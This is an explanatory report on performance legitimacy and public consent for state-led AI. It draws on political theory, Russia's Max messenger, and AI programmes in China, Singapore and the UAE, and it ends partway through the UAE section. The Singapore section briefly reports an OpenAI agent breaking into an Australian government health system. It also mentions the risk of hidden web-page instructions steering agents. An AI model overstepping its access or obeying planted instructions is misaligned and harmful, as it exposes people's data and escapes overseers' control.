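# Performance legitimacy and public consent for state-led AI deployment

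## What performance legitimacy and consent mean

Performance legitimacy is a population's belief that its government has the right to rule because it delivers results, such as growth, order and working services. Scholars most often apply the term to China. Suppose a government that relies on such results installs an AI system to decide which housing subsidy applications go to an inspector. Voters did not choose the system, and no party campaigned on it. A few months later, a survey finds that most people approve of it. Does their approval amount to consent?

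People who tell an interviewer that they approve of a state-run AI system might understand it and want to keep it. But they might also trust the government in general and have first heard of the system from the interviewer, or they might see no point in objecting to something they cannot avoid.

### Legitimacy as a belief

Social scientists mostly follow the German sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe it has the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) lists his three sources of that belief as tradition, faith in the rulers themselves, and trust in the legality of their rule. Philosophers ask whether a government really has the right to rule, whatever anyone believes. The essay *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) opens with both questions: why do people put up with others' power over them, "And should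 they?" A popular dictatorship may be legitimate in Weber's sense but not in the philosophers'. This report uses Weber's sense because public agreement to a government's use of AI is a matter of what people believe.

The British political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber's definition, arguing that a power relationship is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not simply when people believe it is legitimate. The difference matters for a technology that few people understand. Citizens may trust their government and also believe that no official should read their medical records without asking. If a new system reads the records without their knowledge, it fails Beetham's test from the first day because it conflicts with their own standards, but it can fail Weber's only after they find out.

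The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) argued in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that legitimacy makes people feel bound to comply with policies that hurt their own interests, even when they could easily avoid the penalty. Without that sense of obligation, a government must either govern badly or police its citizens heavily. Scharpf added that the need for justification grows with the stakes, so a policy that touches life, liberty or property needs stronger arguments than one that leaves everybody a little better off. On that reasoning, a program that can stop a pension needs a great deal of legitimacy, while a chatbot that gives out library opening hours needs hardly any.

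### Where the belief comes from

In *Politics of Legitimacy* (2026), the sociologist Dingxin Zhao describes three sources of legitimacy as ideal types, which real states mix. Ideological legitimacy rests on values that the state upholds; the early People's Republic had it among Chinese who shared the revolution's ideals. Procedural legitimacy rests on recognised political processes, above all regular competitive elections, which is why voters on the losing side still accept the winner's laws. Performance legitimacy rests on the state's capacity to provide public goods. The standard example is the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party after decades of rapid economic growth.

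Each source of legitimacy also shapes what people expect. Zhao (2017) argued in the Chinese edition, *合法性的政治*, that shared ideology gives a state great capacity but also a greater risk of taking the country in a wrong direction. Under procedural legitimacy, politics is orderly, but people will accept even a terrible decision if it followed the rules. When people judge a state by its results, they become demanding.

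Scharpf's scheme comes from the study of democracies. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) uses Abraham Lincoln's phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people" to distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from decisions that express what the governed want, as in a parliamentary election. Output legitimacy comes from decisions that serve their common interest. For example, nobody elects the governors of an independent central bank, but people accept its interest rates because they expect it to keep prices stable.

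Scharpf's term "output legitimacy" is wider than performance legitimacy. For him, government for the people also requires protection against abuse, so he counts independent courts and guarantees of individual rights on the output side. If the housing system catches more fraud but leaves a wrongly flagged family no way to appeal, it meets only part of what output legitimacy requires on Scharpf's account. A government that publishes the fraud figures but doesn't mention appeals is using the narrower idea of performance legitimacy.

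### A matter of degree

Every government bases its legitimacy partly on results and partly on other grounds. China has no competitive national elections, and the Communist Party's claim to rule relies heavily on what it has delivered, but officials also cite other grounds. In *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, the Harvard political scientist Elizabeth Perry recounts how Wang Qishan, then the party's anti-corruption chief, defended its legitimacy to foreign dignitaries in 2015. He pointed to history and to "the will and choice of the people", and did not mention performance. Singapore holds general elections, and the People's Action Party, which has won all of them since independence, asks voters to judge it largely on housing, safety and income.

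Elected governments elsewhere do the same to a lesser extent. Scharpf found that democracies everywhere combine input and output arguments in varying proportions, and he denied that strength in one could fully make up for weakness in the other. Later, looking back on his career, he said he would now give output legitimacy priority, since the basic reason for having rulers is to solve problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot.

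Nobody voted on the housing system, but nobody votes on interest rates either. States differ in what people can do after such decisions. Scharpf noted that an ordinary law can usually take away a national central bank's independence if its choices keep clashing with what a majority wants. Similarly, an elected government that introduces a disliked AI system risks losing the next election. Where no election can remove the government, people have to rely on its willingness to correct itself.

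Perry doubts that performance legitimacy is really legitimacy. She argues that people who approve of leaders and their programmes do not necessarily grant them a moral right to rule. Weber wanted to know why some regimes keep their people's acceptance when things go badly. In Perry's view, support that depends on good outcomes is satisfaction with a service, whereas Zhao would count it as a source of legitimacy, though a demanding one. Polls taken in good years cannot settle the dispute, because satisfied citizens and loyal ones give the same answers. Perry adds that where the state restricts speech, nobody can know for certain what people believe.

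### Consent, acceptance and compliance

Legitimacy concerns a whole government, while consent, acceptance and compliance concern what people think and do about a particular system. Writers on technology policy often use the last three terms interchangeably.

Consent is agreement by people who know what a system does and could refuse it without serious consequences. Philosophers use a similar definition when they ask whether citizens have agreed to be governed. *Consent by Residence* (Puryear, 2019) gives the usual conditions: the act must be voluntary, the person must know that it counts as consent and roughly to what, and the person must intend to consent. Puryear rejects the intention condition, which leaves knowledge and voluntariness, and he gives a persuasive example. A sign at a port terminal in Barbados told visitors that entering counted as consent to a search. He read it and walked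 in to reach the town, without intending to agree to anything, but he still consented.

Freedom is the harder of the two to satisfy. In the seventeenth century, John Locke held that living in a country expresses tacit consent to its government. David Hume replied with the example of a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) quotes Hume's point that the man can leave only if he will "leap into the ocean and perish". Hume also thought that staying put counts as consent only if a person imagines that the matter depends on his choice, a line reprinted in Pomona College's *Hume on Consent* (2024), and most people born under a government do not imagine this. The American philosopher A. John Simmons set out more exact conditions. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of his view, includes among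 them that people must have a reasonably easy way to dissent and that dissent must not be extremely damaging to them. To illustrate a case that fails these conditions, Simmons imagined a board meeting at which anyone who wished to object had to cut off an arm.

Puryear still defends Locke's side, arguing that people consent if they could reasonably be expected to know what staying means, and that an act can be free even when the person had no alternative. If he is right, residents of a liberal democracy have given general consent to its lawful actions, presumably including lawful AI systems. The defence is less useful for the cases that matter most here, because his claim about freedom concerns liberal democracies, and even his relaxed test of knowledge would be hard to apply to a system the state has kept quiet about.

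Most of what governments do would fail the strict test of consent. People cannot refuse to pay taxes without facing penalties, for example. A lack of consent therefore does not show that a system is wrong. It is more useful to ask how much people know about the system and what they would lose by refusing it.

Acceptance requires less than consent. It is approval reported in a survey, regardless of what the person knows or could refuse. Compliance is using or submitting to a system, regardless of what the person thinks of it. The Russian messaging app Max shows how much consent, acceptance and compliance can differ. Max is not an AI system, but few recent cases have such complete figures. The Russian parliament authorised the app in June 2025, and in the same month President Vladimir Putin said that all government services should move to it. The developer was VK, a Russian technology company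 that the authorities had taken steps to bring under their control.

Compliance was low at first but rose fast. About 6% of Russians used Max in September 2025, according to the Levada Center's *Problems with mobile Internet and blocking of foreign messengers* (2025). Some months later, 68% still told the pollster Russian Field that they did not use it. By spring 2026, Max had more than 107 million registrations, according to official figures. In June, 86.2 million people over the age of 12 opened it at least once, according to Mediascope data reported in Alexander Proskura's *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России* (2026). That put it ahead of Telegram, a foreign-based rival that the authorities had been blocking.

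Acceptance of Max, Russia's national messenger, was high before most people could have tried it. In an August 2025 poll covered in PLUSworld's *About two thirds of Russians welcome national messenger MAX* (2025), 64% supported the idea. Only 58% had known that a national messenger was coming, so some of the support must have come from people who had just learned of it. In November 2026 The Moscow Times' *Глава ВЦИОМа пожаловался, что три четверти россиян не верят в его опросы* (2026) reported that, according to the state-funded pollster VTsIOM, 58% supported Max and were ready to move to it.

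Max lacked consent. *The Kremlin Really Wants Russians To Switch To A New State-Backed Messenger*, a report by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, describes students in Voronezh who could not sit their final exams unless they installed the app, and a woman in St Petersburg who left her job at a municipal agency to avoid it. A shift supervisor at a heating plant falsely told his boss he had downloaded it, and said most of his colleagues did the same. These accounts come from a few people, nearly all under false names, and don't show how common such pressure was. Another student had registered but never used the app, and had no strong feelings about it. But the Warsaw research institute OSW, writing after registrations had passed 107 million, also judged Max unpopular and found that its users tried to limit their use of it. A Moscow musician who teaches privately told Reuters (2026), for *Anything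 but MAX*, that the blocking of Telegram had become a big problem because she has to be in touch with her students almost around the clock. People in her position can still refuse Max, but doing so makes it harder to keep in touch with students.

Each kind of evidence therefore answers its own question. Uptake figures measure compliance, and roughly at that: a registration is not regular use, and opening an app once a month is not much of a habit. Surveys measure acceptance, and only as well as people are willing to answer them. The Moscow Times article also reported VTsIOM's index of public trust in opinion polls, which stood at 25%, down from 43% in 2005. (That too is a survey result.)

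Almost nothing measures consent directly. A study that did would have to check what people knew about a system and what happened to those who refused it. The best natural test would be to explain a system plainly, let people leave it without disadvantage, and count how many stayed. Governments seldom set up such a test, least of all for systems they want everyone to use. The survey on the housing system found that people accept it, but applicants have not consented if they do not know that a program is sorting them or have no other way to get the subsidy.

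### What counts as state-led AI deployment

State-led AI deployment covers AI that a government uses on the public, such as face recognition in a railway station or a score that picks tax returns for audit, and AI that it uses to serve the public, such as a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. It also covers AI that a government pushes into wide use by plan, funding or mandate, even if a company builds and runs it, as with Max. It excludes chatbots that people choose for themselves and software that helps a civil servant tidy up a memo, but includes software that drafts the letter refusing someone a benefit.

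Much of the best evidence comes from digital systems that did not use AI. TraceTogether, Singapore's contact-tracing programme during the Covid-19 pandemic, recorded which devices had been near each other and made no predictions about anyone. Inquiries have reported on such systems, courts have ruled on them, and in some countries pollsters asked about trust both before and after a failure. This kind of evidence is still rare for government systems built on recent AI. Non-AI systems also put citizens in much the same position as AI does, because the state gathers data about people, sorts them by it and makes refusal awkward. It makes little difference at first to someone wrongly turned away by a computer whether the program learned its rule from data or a person wrote it.

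The difference between fixed rules and models that learn from data matters more when people ask who was to blame. Investigators can read a fixed rule and point to the line that was wrong, but a learned model may give a bad answer that nobody, including its makers, can fully explain. The older cases are therefore a better guide to what people will tolerate, and how they react when a government breaks a promise about their data, than to how a government might explain an AI system's mistake.

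## What the theory predicts about success and failure

Long before any state ran an AI system, political scientists were asking why some governments survive bad results. Most of their answers depend on whether people value a government for anything besides what it delivers.

### Support that outlasts results

In *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset distinguished a political system's effectiveness from its legitimacy. Effectiveness is how well the system does what the population and its powerful groups expect of a government. Legitimacy is how far they value its institutions for their own sake and consider them right and proper. He thought effectiveness came mainly from economic development. A system can have one without the other. A well-governed colony, for example, is effective, but many of its subjects believe the colonial power has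 no right to be there. Lipset expected such a system to be less stable than a legitimate one that performs badly.

Lipset drew heavily on the 1930s. Most countries whose people saw their democracy as legitimate kept it through the Depression. Germany was industrial, urban and well educated, which should have favoured democracy, but many important groups there had never accepted the democratic system as proper, and it did not survive the crisis. He concluded that legitimacy affects a democracy's ability to survive "the crises of effectiveness, such as depressions or lost wars".

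Lipset was less clear about whether good results can themselves produce legitimacy. A 2019 blog post that shares the article's title takes him to mean that effectiveness only helped a government stay in power without legitimacy. That reading goes too far, because in 1959 he allowed that effectiveness lasting for generations might create legitimacy. In *The Social Requisites of Democracy Revisited* (1994), he wrote that to attain legitimacy, "what new democracies need above all is efficacy", particularly in the economy. China's fast growth lasted a little over thirty years, which may or may not be long enough to create legitimacy.

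The political scientist David Easton applied a similar distinction to the attitudes of individual citizens. In *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965), he called satisfaction with what the authorities are currently doing specific support, and a lasting attachment to the political system diffuse support. Specific support rises and falls with results, while diffuse support is more like a reservoir of goodwill that helps people tolerate decisions that hurt them. Diffuse support comes partly from upbringing and partly from long experience, so years of decent treatment by officials can slowly build it. The political scientist Pippa Norris instead describes a continuum from opinions about particular politicians to deep beliefs about the nation. On either account, a failed benefits program should lower people's opinion of the minister quickly and their attachment to the state slowly, if at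 all.

### Why good results don't settle the matter

Authoritarian rulers find it hard to build up such a reserve. Samuel Huntington explained why in *The Third Wave* (1991), his study of the countries that became democracies from 1974 onwards. He described a performance dilemma, in which a regime that justifies itself by results loses support when it fails but also weakens itself when it succeeds. Once it has restored order or brought growth, people no longer have the same reason to tolerate it, and growth produces an educated middle class that wants a say in politics.

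Elected governments escape part of the dilemma because voters can separate the people in office from the system that put them there. When elected leaders disappoint people, voters replace them with new leaders, who take over under the same constitution and bring some hope. Where one party always rules, people who are disappointed with the leaders have no obvious way to separate that disappointment from their view of the system.

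Zhao applies a similar argument to China. In a 2009 article discussed in *Performance Legitimacy*, an essay in the student magazine The Politic, he called performance legitimacy "intrinsically unstable because it carries concrete promises", and expected a political crisis as soon as a government breaks them. People can check within a year whether a government has kept a promise to halve hospital waiting times by then, but an ideology's promises are usually about a distant future that nobody can check. Zhao pointed out that the Communist Party kept a high level of legitimacy under Mao Zedong even while its programmes brought economic disaster, because people accepted the suffering as necessary for a better society. By the mid-1980s most urban Chinese no longer believed in communism, so the party could no longer rely on that belief to keep its legitimacy when its policies failed.

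Success also changes what people expect. Yang and Zhao, in *Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle* (2015), wrote that the pressure on the Chinese government had never eased despite its achievements, because performance legitimacy keeps raising expectations. In *Economic Legitimation in a New Era* (2020), Eaton and Hasmath drew on research from China and the post-Soviet countries to argue that growth and rising household incomes are not enough to sustain legitimacy in the long run, partly because citizens keep revising the standard they use to judge the economy.

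An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose that trust in a government and the quality of its results both run from 0 to 100, and that each year trust changes by half the gap between the result and what people expected. Trust starts at 50, and people expect 60. The government delivers 70, ten points more than expected, so trust rises by five points to 55. People now expect 70. The next year the government delivers 70 again, and trust stays the same because the result matches expectations. In the third year the result is 40, which is 30 points below expectations, so trust falls by 15. If people had still expected 60, trust would have fallen by only 10.

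| Year | Result | Trust if people expect last year's result | Trust if people always expect 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 70 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 70 | 55 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

The same three results leave trust at 40 in one case and 50 in the other. When people always expect last year's result, the years in between cancel out, and the total change in trust is half the difference between the latest result and the original expectation. Here the latest result is 40 and the original expectation was 60, so trust falls by 10. Ten more good years before the failure would still have left trust at 40, so a government in this position cannot use past successes to offset a later failure.

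Real expectations probably move more slowly than this, and the one-half fraction is arbitrary. A smaller fraction could represent Easton's diffuse support. If people attached to the system forgive half of each disappointment, the third-year failure causes a loss of 7.5 points instead of 15.

The pressure to perform may also have benefits. Yang and Zhao argued that because the Chinese state depends on performance, it has to change course quickly when its policies have harmful side effects, and that it can do so because social groups have unusually little control over it. If they are right, a government that relies on results should withdraw or repair a failing AI system faster than one that does not.

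### Changing what people judge

A leadership can also try to change the standard by which people judge it. Yuchao Zhu, a political scientist at the University of Regina, described the Chinese leadership doing this in *"Performance Legitimacy" and China's Political Adaptation Strategy* (2011). As The Politic summarises the argument, the party originally justified its rule by the people's consent to the revolution and by Marxist ideology. Both grounds weakened after Mao, and the leadership tried to persuade people that what the government does is sufficient, appropriate and beneficial, rather than recover the old grounds. It offered economic growth, social stability, competent administration and accountability as the things to judge.

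Zhu noticed that as a government becomes more open and accountable, its mistakes become easier to see. Small missteps can then overshadow large achievements, and each improvement adds less to its legitimacy than the one before. For example, a ministry that published the error rate of its fraud-detection model would deserve credit for honesty, but it would also show the public how many innocent people the model flags.

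China's leadership has not relied on performance alone. *Reviving Legitimacy* (Deng and Guo, 2011) lists arguments from responsibility, morality and ideology alongside it. The meaning of performance has also shifted. *Beyond Performance Legitimacy* (Birney, 2017) describes how the government of Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao, in the decade to 2013, added fairness to growth by reforming healthcare, abolishing school fees and ending the agricultural tax. Xi Jinping's leadership followed with a large campaign against corruption. By 2022, official economic growth had slowed to 3%, and *Xi's Law and Order* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) argued that China's rulers were increasingly using law to justify their position. Fighting corruption and governing by law are appeals to procedure, at least in how leaders talk about them, although Birney notes that Xi's leadership strengthened supervision from above while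 suppressing participation from below.

### Predictions for state-run AI

If these arguments are right, people should come to accept an AI system that visibly works, even if nobody consulted them about it. If a tax office's software cuts the wait for refunds from two months to two days, people should approve of the software, though the effect should fade once two days seems normal. Good evidence for this would show approval changing with a system's results while the government behind it stayed the same. High approval alone would not confirm it, since people may approve of a system because they trust whoever runs it, or before they have used it, as with Max.

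Acceptance should fall when people learn of a system's drawbacks, such as whom it wrongly refuses, what data it collects and who else sees the data. Huntington's argument suggests that these drawbacks may matter more over time. Residents get used to the safety that cameras bring, but the cameras are still watching them. Zhao's argument suggests that acceptance should fall most where officials made a definite promise, such as that the police will never see a set of health records, because people can check whether it was kept. Function creep, the use of data for a purpose other than the one announced, should therefore reduce acceptance more than the same use would have if the government had announced it at the start. The prediction fails if people already assumed the worst, or if they learn of the drawbacks and don't mind.

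Failure should do more lasting damage where people have no formal way to challenge it. In some countries, if a program wrongly refuses a family a housing subsidy, the family can appeal, sue, or vote against the minister responsible. These remedies may repair the harm, and they let people blame a particular official without giving up on the whole system. A family without them has more reason to blame the government as a whole.

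This prediction is difficult to test, because courts, opposition parties and reporters also bring failures to light. An elected government may suffer more scandals and steeper falls in approval than an unelected one. That would not contradict Huntington, who expected voters to turn on failing leaders and thought this protected the system. A test would need to measure whether people still trust the political system after they have punished the ministers, and a survey question about "the government" cannot separate trust in the system from opinions of the ministers. A fair comparison would also need failures of similar size and publicity.

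The theory also predicts that governments will try to protect themselves. In the calculation above, an official could limit the damage by lowering expectations, hiding the bad result or persuading people that someone else was responsible. A central government can blame local officials, and any government can blame technology. A ministry can condemn a wrongful refusal as a software fault and keep the credit for its good intentions, though this is awkward if it had presented the software as one of its achievements. Controlling information is a more thorough defence. Holbig observed in *International Dimensions of Legitimacy* (2011) that authoritarian regimes typically combine public displays of consent with the repression of open dissent, and described the two as sides of the same coin.

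Officials who cannot solve a problem may make a show of effort instead. The political scientist Iza Ding calls this performative governance. According to a summary of her work in The Diplomat (2022), she expects it where the public cares a great deal about an issue but the local government lacks the means to fix it. Chinese officials have a personal reason to protect appearances, because their superiors punish them for bad publicity. One official in Hubei province got into trouble for an ill-tempered reply to an online complaint. A chatbot that politely answers complaints without resolving them would fit Ding's description.

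Blame-shifting doesn't prove that a government depends on performance, since elected ministers blame contractors and software too. It would be stronger evidence if governments shifted blame most where they had claimed the most credit, and if doing so worked.

### What holds up support in China

These predictions assume that legitimacy in China depends mostly on results. Several scholars think results matter less than the phrase "performance legitimacy" implies.

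Birney tested whether fair procedure matters to Chinese citizens as well, using a 2012 national survey of 2,300 people in 80 places. Earlier researchers had often compared people's opinions of how corrupt or open officials were with their trust in leaders, but cheerful people may give favourable answers to both questions. Birney's survey therefore asked mostly about experiences, including whether respondents, their families or close friends had run into corruption in the past three years, whether respondents had seen information about how to make suggestions to the government, and whether they could take part in nominating candidates for village or neighbourhood elections. The share who said they could take part in nominations ranged from zero in some places to 65% in others.

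Local leaders might allow open elections only where people already trust them, so trust could explain the elections rather than the reverse. To address this, Birney used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects trust only by affecting how open elections are. Birney chose the year each province held its fifth round of village elections, reasoning that provinces that started late were less equipped to run them. The method works only if late provinces do not differ in other ways that affect trust, and such differences are hard to rule out. As a separate check, Birney compared people only with others in the same county, and the main results held.

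Procedure mattered most at the neighbourhood level. Predicted trust in neighbourhood leaders was halfway between "not much trust" and "relatively trust" where nobody could nominate candidates, and above "relatively trust" where nominations were most open. Corruption, which 23% of respondents reported, lowered trust in neighbourhood leaders and lowered trust in provincial leaders by about half as much, even though most people never deal with a provincial official. Both corruption and economic hardship made people more willing to petition or demonstrate.

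Trust in national leaders did not vary with any of Birney's measures of procedure. It was higher among people who had seen information about the government's health insurance scheme, which supports the idea that performance matters. It was also higher among people with traditional values, which the survey measured by asking about family customs, making one's parents proud and teaching children obedience. County economic growth, the most obvious measure of performance, had no consistent effect on trust at any level.

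On this evidence, a failed local AI system in China should hurt neighbourhood leaders, and perhaps provincial ones, but barely affect the central leadership. This complicates the prediction that failure does more damage to governments without procedural legitimacy, because distance from the public may also protect them. Birney suggests that Beijing escapes blame partly because people have so little contact with it. A national AI system that turned people away in the central government's name would remove some of that distance.

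Perry does not count support as legitimacy, so she would dispute what the survey measured. Birney treats trust in leaders as legitimacy, arguing that the Chinese system chooses the leaders and the public cannot easily separate the leaders from the system. Perry finds that none of Weber's sources of legitimacy fits present-day China. The revolution of 1911 ended traditional authority, Mao's death ended authority based on personal devotion, and the rule of law never prevailed. The regime has nevertheless survived, and she criticises Zhao and Zhu for explaining this by performance alone.

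If support depends on results, hard times should threaten the regime. If the party also has deeper legitimacy, perhaps from its revolution, it may withstand them, though Perry warns that "even the deepest reservoir will eventually evaporate" unless the party renews it. The economy slowed sharply in 2022 and the party stayed firmly in power, which counts a little against Zhao's expectation of an immediate crisis, but one bad year during a pandemic is a weak test. Perry doubts that any sign reliably predicts a loss of legitimacy, and says that "the only definitive proof lies in its demise".

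Other scholars give nationalism and ideology much of the credit. In *Reclaiming Legitimacy in China* (2010), Heike Holbig and Bruce Gilley found that the party drew on economic performance, nationalism, ideology, culture and governance, and that its emphasis was moving from growth and nationalism towards ideology and institutions. According to Holbig's *Remaking the CCP's ideology* (2009), party theorists turned to ideological renewal because they considered performance legitimacy increasingly precarious. Zeng's *The Debate on Regime Legitimacy in China* (2014) found that Chinese scholars pay more attention to ideology than Western scholars do and are more pessimistic about performance legitimacy, although their views varied with where they worked and who funded them.

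Most of this evidence concerns leaders and intellectuals, so it is better evidence of what the party wants people to believe than of what they do believe. Zhao doubts that popular nationalism is strong, and his book discusses its weak development in China since Mao. Birney surveyed ordinary people but did not measure nationalism. Ideology is also hard to separate from results. Tsang and Cheung show in *Has Xi Jinping made China's political system more resilient and enduring?* that Xi's official doctrine includes a promise to upgrade the economy.

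Holbig's work on the international side of legitimacy shows that a government can use its standing abroad to win support at home. If much of that support comes from national pride, a country's reputation in AI could win support for domestic systems that people have little reason to like, and an embarrassing AI failure at a local benefits office would reduce support for the government less than the poor results alone would suggest.

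## How China, Singapore and the UAE present AI to their publics

By late 2026 the governments of China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had all made AI part of what they promised to deliver, publishing plans or targets, offering better services and tying the technology to national prosperity or standing abroad. They differ more in what residents may refuse and in who can overturn a decision made with the help of software.

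### China

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through six areas, including industry, people's wellbeing and the work of government. The State Council wants smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. An agent is an AI program that carries out a task in several steps, such as filling in and submitting a form. The plan does not define penetration, so a phone with an assistant that its owner never opens might count.

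The plan offers the public economic growth and AI in schools, clinics and everyday life. The State Council also promised to assess the employment risks of AI applications and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs.

Local governments had already started adopting AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download, and within weeks cities and districts across the country announced that they had installed it. In February, Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI digital employees" to check documents and pass residents' requests to government departments. The district reported that 95% of requests now went to the right department, up from 70%. It also made a human "guardian" responsible for each digital employee.

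Official success rates like Futian's call for some caution, because local officials have reasons to adopt a system whether or not it works. Zhang and Mora (2023), in *Nothing but symbolic*, spent five years studying a smart transport system in a large Chinese city, which predated current AI models and was meant to pool transport data from public bodies and companies. Officials and firms did what the national programme required while knowing that it would not bring the improvements Beijing expected, which Zhang and Mora call symbolic compliance. Li, Fan and Nie (2025), in *Making governance agile*, were more favourable about AI in a pilot city for digital transformation. They found that it was a "colleague" that helped frontline staff make decisions, but also a "cage" that regulated their behaviour at each stage of a service. Two cities are too few to show which pattern is typical.

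The central government seems to have had the same worry. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, issued guidelines for large AI models in government offices. They told agencies to use the models as assistants, guard against invented answers, and avoid "digital formalism", the official term for digital projects that look modern but add to the workload of junior staff. The warnings may well prevent mistakes, but they would also make it easier for Beijing to blame a local office that ignored them.

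Chinese law gives people considerable rights to refuse AI systems. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a person may ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their rights, and may refuse a decision made by automated means alone. Rules that took effect in June 2025 forbid organisations to make face recognition the only way of proving identity where another method would do. But the 2021 law also excuses state bodies from telling people about the use of their data if doing so would interfere with the bodies' duties, so people may not know there is a system to refuse. People can challenge an agency's decision by asking a higher office to reconsider it or by suing the agency, but the courts that hear these suits work under the Communist Party's leadership, and no opposition party can take up the case.

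### Singapore

Singapore's slogan is "AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World". Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said at the United Nations in September 2026 that the aim includes better public services as well as adoption by business, according to AsiaOne's *Public good is Singapore's 'North Star' for its AI vision* (2026). The economic promise is also large. *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, her speech to a technology conference in May, describes national AI "missions" in four sectors that together produce over 40% of GDP. The prime minister chairs the council that oversees the missions.

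Singapore's government has given much of its own AI to its staff first. More than half of the country's 150,000 public officers already use Pair, a government chatbot for writing and research, according to the trade publication Marketing-Interactive. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* reported that GovTech, the government's technology agency, planned to offer every officer an AI agent, a "secure personal digital assistant", later in 2026. Built-in limits would stop the agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government.

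Singapore has also tested AI agents on work close to decisions about people's lives. For about four months from August 2025, three Singapore agencies and Google tried out agents that could operate a computer. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes three uses: checking government websites for faults, testing chatbots for safety, and guiding applicants or social workers through applications for social assistance. In the website test, the agent found the dead pages and filler text that the testers had planted. The agency judged that an agent guiding people through applications could reduce the need for helplines and in-person help. It also listed risks, including leaks of personal data and hidden instructions on a web page that make an agent do something its user never asked for. It recommended that a person approve risky actions beforehand, and that checks afterwards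 be enough only where the action is reversible and people can seek redress.

In September and October 2026 ministers promised more safeguards. Teo wrote on 17 September that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, with layers of standards covering areas from aircraft manufacture to airport management. She said that Singapore would build its safeguards alongside adoption, and that neither passengers nor crew would board a plane without such assurances (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

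The comparison leaves out a difference that matters for consent. Unlike airline passengers, who can stay at home or take a train if they distrust the airline, people who apply for social assistance cannot take their application to another government, so they may keep using the agency even if they don't trust it.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health system. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later, according to AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026). The incident led at least three Singaporean MPs to ask what their own government was doing about such risks. Teo replied on 6 October that no Singapore agency had received a report of an attack by an unsupervised agent. The next day her deputy, Tan Kiat How, told Parliament that existing rules applied and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen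 them, according to *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026).

A week later the government released a starter kit for testing agents, which checks the tools they use, the data they open and the decisions they make, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026). On 4 November Jasmin Lau, another of Teo's deputies, told Parliament that GovTech was developing an internal registry of the agents that agencies deploy and the officers responsible for them. "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," she said (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026). The registry would let an agency find the officer behind a mistake, but Lau did not promise that the public could search it.

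Ministers have been slower to make safeguards compulsory. In May 2026 the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked how the government would ensure human accountability for agents that deal with the public, and what would turn its framework for agents into enforceable standards. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) answered that the framework was guidance, and that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review and should tell people when they are dealing with an agent. In July another MP, Alex Yeo, asked whether the ministry would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect individuals. The ministry pointed to existing laws and sector guidelines, and said it would continue to study the matter. For now, human review is good practice in Singapore, and a general right to it would need a new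 law.

Residents can still decline some of these services. When the government tested a new chatbot for official information in August 2026, the agencies behind it said it would not replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). As long as those helplines are well staffed, people can easily refuse the chatbot. It is harder to refuse software that an officer uses behind the counter, because the applicant may not know about it. The Personal Data Protection Act, which lets customers hold companies to account for how they handle personal data, does not apply to public agencies, and a separate law governs data inside the government. People who dispute a decision can appeal to the agency, ask a court to review it, or take it to their MP at regular sessions for such complaints, and they can also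 vote.

The government also promises training to workers who fear losing their jobs. Since 2024, Singaporeans aged 40 and over have had an extra S$4,000 of credit for approved courses, not all of them about AI. The government also plans an institute to train more than 150,000 public officers in AI, according to *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026), published in the ruling party's magazine, Petir. In November 2025, the MP Poh Li San asked what would help civil servants made redundant by AI agents. Training may not solve this problem, because officers who learn to supervise agents could still lose their jobs if their agency needs fewer supervisors than it once needed clerks.

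### The UAE

Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, acted before the federal government. In January 2025 it announced a digital strategy worth 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) and said it would be the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. It intends to automate all its processes and has forecast that the strategy will add 24 billion dirhams to its economy and create more than 5,000 jobs. In October 2025 its public services app, TAMM, gained AutoGov, a feature that can handle recurring tasks such as licence renewals without the user starting each one.

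The federal government then set its own target of moving half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* lists the promised benefits as lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster, more efficient services. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president, oversees the taskforce, and the minister of cabinet affairs chairs it.

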